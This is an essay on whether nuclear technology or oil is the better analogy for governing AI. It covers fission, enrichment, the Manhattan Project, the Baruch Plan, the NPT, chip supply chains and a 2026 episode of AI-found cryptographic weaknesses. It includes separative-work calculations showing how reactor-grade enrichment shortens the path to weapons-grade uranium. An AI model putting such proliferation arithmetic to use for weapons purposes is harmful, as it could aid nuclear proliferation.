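# Nuclear technology and oil as analogies for governing AI

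## Nuclear technology, oil and AI, and why they are compared

AI governance is the work of steering artificial intelligence through laws, agreements and institutions. The field has little history of its own, so people in it often reason from older technologies, particularly nuclear technology and oil. Nuclear technology produced both bombs and power stations, and from the 1940s states tried to contain it through treaties, inspections and control of supplies. Oil fuelled the armies and economies of the twentieth century, and states fought over, hoarded, embargoed and taxed it. People who compare AI to uranium usually go on to ask how to stop it spreading, while those who compare it to oil are more likely to ask how to secure a supply.

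Judging either comparison requires some knowledge of physics and economics, because much depends on material facts, such as how hard something is to make and how easily others can copy it.

### Fission and the two routes to bomb material

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus. When a neutron hits a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus usually breaks in two and releases energy and two or three more neutrons. Those neutrons can split further nuclei, and if on average one from each fission does so, the reaction sustains itself. Reactor operators hold the average at one, which produces steady heat to boil water and drive a turbine. A bomb brings enough material together quickly enough for the reaction to multiply through about eighty generations in roughly a millionth of a second. Splitting every nucleus in a kilogram of uranium-235 would release roughly the energy of 18,000 tonnes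 of TNT.

Fissile material is uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction in a bomb or reactor, and it is the hardest part of a bomb to obtain. One way to produce it is enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. The two are chemically the same, so a plant has to separate them by weight, and their weights differ by little more than 1 per cent. Modern plants turn the uranium into a gas and spin it in a long series of centrifuges, each of which slightly raises the share of uranium-235.

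Most power reactors need uranium enriched to a few per cent uranium-235, and weapons need about 90 per cent. Of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. Enriching it to 4 per cent means removing roughly 825 of the other atoms, and going on to 90 per cent means removing only about 167 more. A country that makes its own reactor fuel has therefore already done most of the work of enriching uranium for a bomb, and it can do the rest with the same kind of machine.

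The other route uses plutonium, which hardly exists in nature. In any reactor that burns ordinary uranium fuel, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns, over several days, into plutonium-239. To extract it, a reprocessing plant dissolves the spent fuel in acid and separates the plutonium chemically. This is simpler than enrichment because plutonium and uranium are different elements, but the radiation is so intense that workers have to do it by remote control behind thick shielding. A large power reactor produces roughly 200 kilograms of plutonium a year, and the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki contained about six. Power-reactor plutonium is less suited to bombs, however, because fuel that stays in a reactor for years builds up other forms of plutonium that make a bomb harder to design. Weapons programmes therefore prefer to take the fuel out early.

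These shared steps make nuclear energy the standard example of a dual-use technology, one with both civilian and military uses. A finished power station is very different from a bomb, but the plants that enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel can supply material for either. A government would build much the same plants whether or not its intentions were peaceful.

### Oil as a traded fuel

Crude oil is a mixture of hydrocarbons that companies pump from underground rock, and almost nobody burns it unrefined. A refinery heats it and separates it into petrol, diesel, jet fuel, heavy fuel oil and the raw materials for plastics. Crudes differ in density and sulphur content, and a refinery built for one kind may process another poorly, so a country with plenty of crude can still run short of jet fuel.

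Reserves are the oil that companies have found and can extract at a profit with existing methods, so the figure rises when prices go up or drilling improves. They are spread very unevenly across the world. A group of Western companies nicknamed the Seven Sisters once dominated the industry. After a wave of nationalisations that peaked in the 1970s, state-owned companies came to control about 90 per cent of oil and gas reserves, according to the *Texas National Security Review*'s *Book Review Roundtable*.

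Pipelines and tankers carry oil from exporters to importers, often through a few narrow straits and a few very large installations. *If Compute is the New Oil*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, mentions the 2019 drone strikes on two Saudi processing plants, which disrupted nearly half of the kingdom's production. Oil at sea can go almost anywhere, and one exporter's barrel can usually replace another's, so buyers everywhere pay close to a single world price. An importer that loses one supplier can often buy from another, but it pays more, and so does everyone else. People cannot replace their cars, ships and boilers in a few weeks, so they keep buying oil when it becomes expensive, and a modest shortfall can raise the price steeply.

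Oil is also dual-use, though more loosely than uranium. The same diesel can power a lorry or a tank without further processing, and no one can tell from the fuel which it will go to. Because oil is used up, an army or an economy needs fresh deliveries every day, and a state that cuts them off can do serious damage once its opponent's stocks run low. A government that has built a stockpile of nuclear bombs, however, needs very little more fissile material from anyone.

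### How companies make and run an AI model

A current AI model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them. Developers set the weights through training, which starts with roughly random values and a vast collection of text. The program predicts each word from the words before it, and the training software measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After trillions of words, the predictions become very good. Developers then train the model further on worked examples and graded tasks until it can follow instructions, write software or carry out long jobs with little supervision.

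All this takes compute, the processing capacity supplied by many thousands of specialised chips working at once in data centres. Running the finished model, called inference, also takes compute. Each request needs far less than training did, but a popular model may serve hundreds of millions of people. CSIS reported that data centres used 4.4 per cent of American electricity in 2023 and cited a projection that this share would triple by 2028.

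Chips and weights pose very different control problems. An advanced chip is a physical object that only a handful of factories can produce. *The Great AI Game*, a paper from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), draws a contrast with oil: importers can buy oil in several markets, but one or two companies control each of several layers of the AI supply chain. Weights are a computer file. Anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable hardware and make more copies at almost no cost. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and nobody can recall these models once they are out. According to the oiip paper, open models have repeatedly closed most of the gap with frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, within months. Uranium and oil cannot be copied. A thief who takes a kilogram of plutonium has only that kilogram to use, and the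 owner has a kilogram less. Much of the disagreement over which analogy suits AI arises because some people have chips in mind and others have weights.

AI is also a general-purpose technology, meaning that it improves over time and people use it across most of the economy, as they do electricity. Economists usually add that such a technology leads to further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Nuclear weapons don't fit this description, and nuclear power does only one job, making heat. Oil comes closer because it fuels a general-purpose technology, the internal combustion engine. The distinction matters for governance because restricting a general-purpose technology affects much of the economy. Limiting uranium enrichment inconveniences a small number of power companies, whereas limiting AI in general affects hospitals, schools, banks and software firms as well as any weapons laboratory.

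### When an asset is strategic

People who compare AI with uranium or oil generally agree that it is "strategic", a word that officials and lobbyists use freely. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, tried to give it a definite meaning. The two political scientists complained that debates on the matter suffer from faulty rules of thumb, and that some speakers call an asset strategic mainly to advance an agenda. Their own test takes the form of a product:

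strategic level of an asset = importance × externality × nationalisation

Importance is the asset's military or economic usefulness. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the decision-maker, and this factor measures how far companies or military organisations pursuing their own interests would fail to do what is best for the country as a whole. Nationalisation is the degree to which those wider costs and benefits stay within one nation rather than spill over to its rivals. The term does not refer here to governments taking over companies.

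Because the factors are multiplied, a score near zero on any one of them makes the product small. Bread is extremely important, but bakers already have good reason to supply it, so in peacetime no government needs a national strategy for it. A discovery in basic science may score high on externality because it brings large benefits that no single company could capture. But if the discoverers publish it, rival countries gain as much as the home country does, so it scores low on the third factor.

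Ding and Dafoe distinguished three kinds of strategic externality by the way in which private decisions go wrong:

- Cumulative: early leaders build up advantages of scale and experience until latecomers can hardly enter. Jet engines are an example. A private investor may refuse the heavy early losses, and the country may then find itself shut out of the industry for decades.
- Infrastructure: the asset raises the performance of many other industries, as railways and electricity did. Its makers collect only part of that gain, so they invest less than would suit the nation.
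- Dependency: the asset has few substitutes and comes from few suppliers, some of them foreign and possibly hostile. Each buyer takes the cheapest offer and leaves the risk of a cut-off to the country at large.

Oil is mainly a case of dependency. An airline that buys the cheapest fuel has little reason to pay for enough storage to supply the whole country during a blockade, so governments hold reserves. Oil's score on nationalisation depends on the circumstances, because a naval blockade hurts one country and helps its enemy, while a rise in the world price hurts importers in rival countries alike.

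The cumulative and dependency logics both apply to some extent to fissile material, because enrichment takes years of experience and countries that cannot do it must buy their reactor fuel from those that can. The trade also creates an externality, since a company that sells enrichment equipment abroad keeps the profit while its own government and others bear the risk of another nuclear state. The formula accounts less well for the danger that leads many people to mention nuclear weapons, which is that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe for all sides. Because that harm does not favour one nation over its rivals, it adds little to the third factor, even though it may be the best reason for governments to act. The framework is a guide to rivalry between states, so anyone worried mainly about an AI disaster that would harm everyone needs something else as well.

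All three logics apply strongly to advanced AI chips. The factories that make them are a clear example of cumulative advantage, the chips support a general-purpose technology, and most countries depend on foreign suppliers for them. The logics apply less strongly to the models that run on the chips. These models also raise productivity across many industries, but when a developer publishes a model's weights, foreign companies can use them on the same day as domestic ones, and the developer's country loses much of its advantage.

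### Who uses which comparison

Company leaders have done much to popularise the nuclear comparison. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever named nuclear energy as a common historical example of a technology whose risks need to be addressed in advance. They proposed that projects above some threshold of capability or compute should eventually be overseen by "something like an IAEA", a reference to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Scholars have followed, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case.

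The comparison has also been made at the United Nations. In September 2026 a candidate for Secretary-General called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). A week later Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, addressed the Security Council, and both wanted governments to cooperate on safety standards. According to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026), Altman named international standards, prompt reporting of incidents and secure channels for sharing them. Together these are much weaker than an inspectorate. OpenAI had also called that week for a global coalition on AI safety under American leadership, as Ruberry reported in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (2026). The day before the session, President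 Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI. In November the sitting Secretary-General urged states to set up safeguards within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

The oil comparison is more common among people concerned with supply and national advantage. The US State Department has made it close to official doctrine. The declaration that opens its Pax Silica initiative, a coalition to secure AI supply chains, recalls a twentieth century of oil and steel and adds that "the 21st century runs on compute and the minerals that feed it". Evertiq's *US launches “Pax Silica” initiative to secure global AI supply chains* (2026) also quotes this line. In January 2026, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary in charge of the initiative, said at the Hudson Institute, a Washington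 think tank, that the United States started it because opponents were using American dependence on their supplies as a means of coercion. Oil importers have the same worry about crude that he described about chips and minerals.

Some analysts defend the oil comparison. Russell and McGravey (2025), in *Digital oil*, argue that it fits AI and chips better than the nuclear comparison does, because private companies dominate both industries, states compete over them and their supply chains are vulnerable. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, likens compute to oil and steelmaking capacity as a scarce, concentrated and controllable resource. It concedes that this view is controversial, because some people see compute as only one input alongside talent and data, and others think it is too abundant to control, especially as developers keep finding ways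 to do more with less.

CSIS accepts the comparison between oil and compute only in part. Both require huge upfront investment and support civilian economies as well as armed forces. But compute, unlike oil, does not come from a single site. It depends on chips, software, energy and data centres, and each could be a chokepoint, a stage of supply with so few sources that whoever controls it can cut others off. CSIS concludes that an oil-style embargo would be harder to impose, and that more parties would have some limited leverage. Leicht asked in *Datacenter Delusions* whether any country could grow rich as an "AI oil state", after the United States announced a deal for an Emirati company to buy and run a large number of advanced chips. The doubt is reasonable, because the Emirates own their oil but have to buy the chips from abroad.

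### Three questions for every case

The nuclear and oil cases cover very different subjects, from a failed plan for international ownership of the atomic bomb to the budgets of oil-rich governments. Asking the same three questions about nuclear technology, oil and AI makes it possible to compare them.

Proliferation is the spread of a weapon or dangerous capability to more holders. Objects, skills and knowledge can all spread, but at different speeds. The idea of fission travelled between laboratories within weeks of its discovery, while enrichment plants took years to build. The weights of a published AI model can be sent across the world in an afternoon, but the ability to make the best chips has stayed with very few firms.

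Who could withhold a technology depends on whether it needs an excludable input, one that its holders can keep from others, and on how long those others would take to find a substitute. It also depends on whether the holders can agree among themselves, since a single willing seller may undo a boycott.

Verification means checking that a party keeps an agreement, using methods that the other parties trust. Physical evidence makes this much easier. Inspectors can weigh uranium and find traces of it on a wall, and observers can follow an oil tanker from port to port. Inspectors could also count the chips in a data centre, but from the outside, chips training a forbidden model look much like chips answering customers' questions.

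## The American bomb monopoly and the 1946 plan for international ownership

From July 1945 to August 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It tried to protect this monopoly through secrecy, and in 1946 it also offered to hand the technology over to an international owner. Both efforts failed, and both now have counterparts in proposals for AI.

### Szilard and the neutron papers

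The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before chemists in Berlin discovered fission. He patented the idea and later assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He was in New York by early 1939, when he asked other physicists to stop publishing results that would show whether uranium could sustain such a reaction.

The crucial number was how many neutrons each fission released. Szilard and Enrico Fermi, working in separate teams at Columbia University, found it was about two and held back their papers. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused to do the same, and published its first results in March and an estimate of 3.5 neutrons on 22 April. Two days later the Hamburg chemist Paul Harteck and a colleague wrote to the German army about the prospect of a new kind of explosive.

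Szilard needed every capable laboratory to agree, and there were many. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that teams in many countries knew in advance how important the technology might be.

Secrecy worked better once the war had begun. By mid-1940 American journals were holding back papers on fission. At Szilard's urging, Fermi also withheld measurements showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. Walther Bothe in Germany tested graphite that was probably impure and concluded it would not work, and the German programme came to depend on heavy water, which was very scarce. Historians disagree about how much this mattered, because the German army also thought pure graphite too expensive.

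In 1942, however, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals no longer carried anything about fission. He concluded that the Americans must be working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to say so.

### The Manhattan Project

Szilard also helped to start the American programme. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter that Szilard had helped to draft, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. Government research went slowly until 1941, when a British committee concluded that a bomb was feasible. Roosevelt then approved a full-scale effort, and in 1942 the army took charge of what became known as the Manhattan Project.

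By the end of 1945 the Manhattan Project had cost about $2 billion, or more than $30 billion in today's money. It employed about 130,000 people at its peak. About 90 per cent of the money went on producing fissile material, and only about 4 per cent on Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico where J. Robert Oppenheimer's scientists designed the bombs. Nobody knew which method of making the material would work best, so the army paid for several at once. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee it built three kinds of enrichment plant, one of which used more than 13,000 tonnes of silver from the Treasury in its magnets. At Hanford in Washington State it built reactors to make plutonium. By early August 1945 these sites had produced enough material for three bombs. The army tested one in New Mexico and dropped the other two on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

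General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, allowed people to know only what their work required. Most workers at Oak Ridge did not know what they were making, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became President in April 1945.

The fear of a German bomb, which had justified the project, proved mistaken. German officials had decided in 1942 against an industrial programme, and in November 1944 American investigators found papers in Strasbourg that showed how little progress German scientists had made. Work at Los Alamos continued, though one physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left.

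### Espionage and the end of the monopoly

Groves kept the project hidden from Germany and Japan, but Soviet intelligence had several sources inside it. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, independently passed on information about the same design, so Soviet scientists could check one account against the other. In August 1945 the American government itself published an official history of the project, the Smyth Report, which left out the bomb's design but revealed which methods of making fissile material had worked.

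The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a close copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki, on 29 August 1949. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved it a year or two. The project's speed depended largely on obtaining uranium and building reactors, which spies could not do. The Soviet government used prison labour and took ore from eastern Germany and Czechoslovakia as well as from its own territory.

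American forecasts of when the Soviet Union would get the bomb had varied widely. In September 1944 two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, advised that other countries could catch up within four years, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a history of the early attempts to govern the bomb. Groves thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty, because he had a low opinion of Soviet industry and believed that the United States and Britain had secured most of the world's good uranium ore. He underestimated how much poor ore the Soviet government would be willing to mine. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test, a CIA estimate still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. An American aircraft had already collected radioactive debris from the explosion, and Truman announced the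 test on 23 September.

Meanwhile, the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 tightened secrecy. It made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, and it ended cooperation with Britain, an ally whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in October 1952. The act probably delayed Britain more than it delayed the Soviet Union, which already had the design.

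### How international ownership would have worked

Some scientists expected the monopoly to be short and wanted to reach an agreement before it ended. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet government about the project and open talks on controlling it. Neither did. After Hiroshima the idea of international control spread well beyond scientists. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute its popularity to fear of the bomb, the recent experience of a terrible war and the new prestige of scientists. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy.

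To prepare a proposal for the commission, the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official, and David Lilienthal, a former head of a large public power agency. Oppenheimer was the leading scientist among the committee's consultants, who completed the Acheson-Lilienthal Report in March 1946.

The consultants rejected the obvious scheme, a ban on bombs enforced by inspectors. Since the same plants could supply either reactors or bombs, inspectors would have had to notice small diversions of material and guess at each government's intentions. The consultants proposed to take the dangerous activities away from governments altogether:

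1. A new UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, would own and run every uranium mine, every enrichment plant and every plant that produced plutonium in quantity.
2. Governments and companies could carry on with safer work, including research and power generation, under the authority's licence and inspection. It would sell them "denatured" fuel, which was supposed to be useless for bombs.
3. The authority would distribute its own plants among several countries, so that no government could gain a decisive lead by seizing those on its territory.
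4. The United States would transfer its knowledge, plants and bombs to the authority in stages.

International ownership would have made cheating much easier to recognise. No government would have had a lawful reason to mine uranium or build an enrichment plant, so an inspector who found one would not have needed to prove what it was for. A determined government could still have sent soldiers to seize the international authority's plants and gone on to build a bomb, but other countries would have known about the seizure at once. The government would then have needed time to turn the material into weapons, and its neighbours could have used that time to take over the plants on their own soil.

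Zaidi and Dafoe point out that nuclear fuel cannot be denatured, or made unusable in bombs, in the way the plan's consultants assumed. A state can enrich diluted uranium again, and it can make a bomb from power-reactor plutonium, though with more difficulty. Power stations would therefore have needed much closer control than the consultants intended.

### What Baruch changed, and why the talks failed

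Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the UN commission. By the time Baruch did so, on 14 June 1946, he had altered it considerably. He demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which could include atomic attack, and he wanted to end the power of the Security Council's permanent members, including the Soviet Union, to veto its decisions on atomic matters. He also left mining and refining to private companies. This weakened the report's simple test for cheating, because a uranium mine that the authority didn't own would no longer have been suspicious in itself.

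The order of the steps was just as important. Baruch wanted to start with a survey of Soviet uranium resources and let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have abandoned the process with little loss after the Soviet Union had revealed its secrets.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a plan that put disarmament first. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would remain. Only the United States had any weapons to destroy, and it would have had to destroy them before it had good evidence that the Soviet Union was not building its own bombs.

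Neither government stopped work on atomic weapons during the talks, and in July the United States exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. At the end of December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a rejection because the plan needed Soviet consent.

Many accounts blame Baruch for the plan's failure, particularly his attack on the veto. The attack gained him very little and gave the Soviet Union an easy objection. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that the veto was probably worthless strategically, because if a great power had broken the agreement, the only real sanction would have been a threat of war, whatever the voting rules. But dropping the demand would not have settled which side had to take the first risk.

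Another explanation is that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American nuclear dominance, as Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) conclude in a RAND study that Hatz reviews. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *you need to know about the baruch plan*, describes the exchange as intrusive inspections in return for "a pinky promise" of eventual American disarmament. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, argues more generally that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would benefit humanity. This is true but incomplete, since ten governments voted for the plan. Most of them had little nuclear industry to surrender, so what a country stood to lose seems to have mattered more than a general attachment to sovereignty.

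Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. The discovery of a Soviet spy ring and a dispute over Soviet troops in Iran had damaged relations early in 1946, and by the middle of the year both sides were negotiating largely for propaganda. This account is the most convincing because Stalin had made the bomb an urgent priority in August 1945, and no version of the plan would have let him finish it. Still, historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones, and the episode is a single case.

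### Calls for a Manhattan Project for AI

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to win the race for advanced AI. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called that race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) quotes both and argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She wants the American government to have more time to address the dangers of advanced AI, and a race would make that time harder to get.

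Gibbons does find one part of the comparison useful. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and she argues that the heads of AI companies also make decisions as individuals that could eventually harm millions of people. The harm would be less direct, occurring when other people misused a model. The comparison may overstate the executives' freedom. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them.

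The Manhattan Project may be a poor model for AI for other reasons too. In 1942 only a government would pay for several enormous factories that might not work, to make a product with no market. Private companies already spend far more on AI data centres each year than the project's entire budget, so a government programme would mainly change who controlled the work and how secret it was. The Manhattan Project also had a definite end, because a test could show whether the bomb worked. AI developers have no comparable test of when they have finished. Germany, the project's original rival, had dropped out three years before the first test, which weakens the case for citing the project as a reason to race.

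### Proposals for a single international developer

Others would rather revive the 1946 plan. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024), whose study is also in Hatz's review, explicitly return to the Acheson-Lilienthal idea of international control. Guerreschi leads the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, which is trying to persuade people close to President Trump to support a treaty with China. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) includes a milder version, a joint body that would give more countries access to advanced AI but would not have a monopoly on developing it.

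A consortium with a monopoly on training very large models would share the main advantage of the 1946 plan. Inspectors who found anyone else training one would not have to argue about the purpose, because the training itself would be unlawful. But they would first have to find it among data centres doing permitted work.

Seizure would be a greater problem with AI. A government that captured an enrichment plant in 1946 would still have had to make the bombs, but one that captured a data centre holding a finished model could start using it the same day. The seizure would give other members useful warning only if the weights were stored elsewhere or could not be unlocked without their consent.

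Zaidi and Dafoe list further differences, most of which make international ownership harder for AI. Governments owned the nuclear plants of the 1940s, whereas private companies develop most AI and already sell it around the world. They add that nuclear weapons bring little extra strategic value once a country can reliably retaliate after an attack. AI has no obvious point at which a larger lead stops being useful, so a country that is ahead has more reason to refuse to share. They think relations between today's great powers may be less hostile than in 1946. But AI has not destroyed a city, and the destruction of two cities did much to get the original plan taken seriously.

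### The NSA and cryptography research in 2026

Szilard's problem arose again in 2026, this time in mathematics. Much of the encryption that protects banking, email and websites relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. In July, Anthropic reported that one of its models, working largely alone for about 60 hours, had found a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that HAWK's designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme from the American standards process.

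More sensitive discoveries followed in private. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics. VandeHei reported that Google had also told the government that progress was faster than expected, and that the companies thought they could plausibly break encryption with enough compute.

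Accounts of the government's response conflict. The *New York Times* reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei also described a request to pause, but said it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. The companies announced no pause in their joint statement. Two days later Reuters reported that all three had paused work and that new rules might require security clearances and let the government see findings first (Constantin, 2026, *NSA AI cryptography curbs*). On 8 December the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

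The companies acknowledged that they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their strongest models and decided not to publish their methods. They also said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

They are better placed than Szilard was in one respect, because only a few companies need to agree and all of them are American. But at least two found weaknesses independently within months, which suggests that others can too. The companies themselves pointed out that other countries have laboratories too. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser makes a similar argument in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She supports care over what to disclose but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country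 or a handful of laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument does not depend on that.

The other weaknesses of wartime secrecy have also reappeared. VandeHei reported that intelligence officials feared China would steal the work, much as the Soviet Union had obtained the bomb's design through Fuchs and Hall. Outsiders also noticed a gap in what was published. In October, well before the official warnings, Birch remarked that cryptography was conspicuously absent from the hundreds of mathematics papers OpenAI had just released.

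A stolen method for breaking a cipher could be more useful than a stolen bomb design. Soviet scientists had the bomb plans but still needed four years to build the industry that produced the plutonium. Someone who learned the cipher method would need only computers, although few organisations could use it at first if it took a great deal of compute.

However, secrecy does not need to last as long here as it did in the 1940s. There was no defence against an atomic bomb, so the secret would have had to last indefinitely. Encryption can be replaced, and on 2 December the NSA and other agencies urged organisations to move to the post-quantum standards immediately. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. If the methods stay secret until most organisations have done the same, secrecy will have served most of its purpose. It will not protect messages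 that an eavesdropper has already recorded, because new encryption cannot be applied to them.

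## The non-proliferation bargain and the control of nuclear supplies

After the plan for international ownership failed, the United States kept its nuclear technology largely to itself for another seven years. By 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain had both tested bombs, so secrecy protected much less. The American government then began to share civilian nuclear technology in return for promises about weapons. Fifteen years later a similar exchange became the basis of a treaty that nearly every country has joined.

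### Atoms for Peace

President Eisenhower announced the new policy in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953. He proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their fissile material to an international agency, which would use it for medicine, farming and electricity. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957, but it never became the bank of nuclear material that Eisenhower described. Most aid went directly from one country to another. American officials signed cooperation agreements with dozens of governments, trained their scientists and supplied small research reactors. The Soviet Union did much the same for its allies.

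The historian Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, argues that Eisenhower also wanted to make nuclear development legitimate despite its risks, to draw public attention away from the military atom and to shape the new world order. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* notes that American and Soviet commercial interests competed to sell nuclear power technology to developing countries. A seller who insisted on strict conditions could lose the customer to a rival.

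The aid spread knowledge as well as machines. At a UN conference in Geneva in 1955, scientists released much previously secret information, and French delegates described the chemistry of extracting plutonium from spent fuel. Canada supplied India with a research reactor, CIRUS, and the United States supplied the heavy water for it. Indian engineers, some trained in America, then built their own reprocessing plant. India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but neither supplier had secured inspection rights.

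### What the treaty's members exchanged

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in 1970. The five members that had tested a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons but promise not to transfer them or help anyone else make them. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept IAEA safeguards on their nuclear material.

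Countries without weapons receive two promises in return. Article IV recognises their right to civilian nuclear energy and commits members to exchange equipment and information for it. Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. Countries without weapons also gain some assurance that their neighbours are not building bombs, although the treaty does not list this as part of the exchange. For a country that did not want its own nuclear weapons, this assurance may have been the best reason to join.

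Countries have complained that the treaty is unequal since it began. Those without nuclear weapons gave up the option immediately and accepted inspections, while the nuclear powers promised only to negotiate disarmament, with no deadline and no inspections. India called this discriminatory and never joined, and neither did Pakistan or Israel. Some governments did win a 25-year limit on the treaty, with a review conference every five years, but in 1995 the members extended it indefinitely. After that, countries without weapons could no longer threaten to let it lapse if the nuclear powers did not disarm. Any member can still leave on three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

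### How much of the work is done at reactor grade

Making reactor fuel takes a country most of the way to bomb material, and a short calculation shows how far.

Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. A plant takes in feed, such as natural uranium, and divides it into an enriched product and a depleted remainder, known as tails. Let F, P and W be the masses of feed, product and tails in kilograms, and let f, p and w be the share of uranium-235 in each. Then:

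separative work = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f)

where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

V is zero for an even mixture of uranium-235 and uranium-238 and rises as the mixture gets closer to pure uranium-235 or pure uranium-238. The formula therefore measures how much better separated the two isotopes are at the end than at the start.

Suppose a plant makes 1 kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 per cent uranium-235 from natural uranium, which contains 0.711 per cent, and leaves tails at 0.3 per cent. No uranium-235 is lost, so the feed must weigh (0.90 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003), or about 218 kilograms, and the tails weigh about 217. V is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed. The separative work is mass times V for the product, plus the same for the tails, minus the same for the feed, which is about 193 separative work units.

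Now suppose the operators stop at reactor grade, here 4 per cent. Each kilogram at 4 per cent takes 5.28 units, and they would need 24.2 kilograms of it to make 1 kilogram at 90 per cent. By the time they have that much reactor fuel, they have done about 128 of the 193 units, or 66 per cent. The same method gives the figures for higher levels:

| Level reached | Kilograms needed for 1 kg at 90 per cent | Share of the work already done |
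|---|---|---|
| 4 per cent | 24.2 | 66 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 4.6 | 90 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 1.5 | 98 per cent |

A government in a hurry could reduce the work further if it had plenty of reactor fuel and was willing to discard uranium still enriched to 2 per cent. Each kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 per cent would then require 44 kilograms of fuel but only about 34 more units of work, less than a fifth of the work needed when starting from natural uranium.

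An enrichment plant just big enough to supply one large power station could make material for about twenty bombs a year if its operators reconfigured it. The power station needs about 20 tonnes of fresh fuel a year, which takes about 105,000 units of enrichment work to produce. The uranium for one bomb, assuming 25 kilograms enriched to 90 per cent, takes about 4,800 units.

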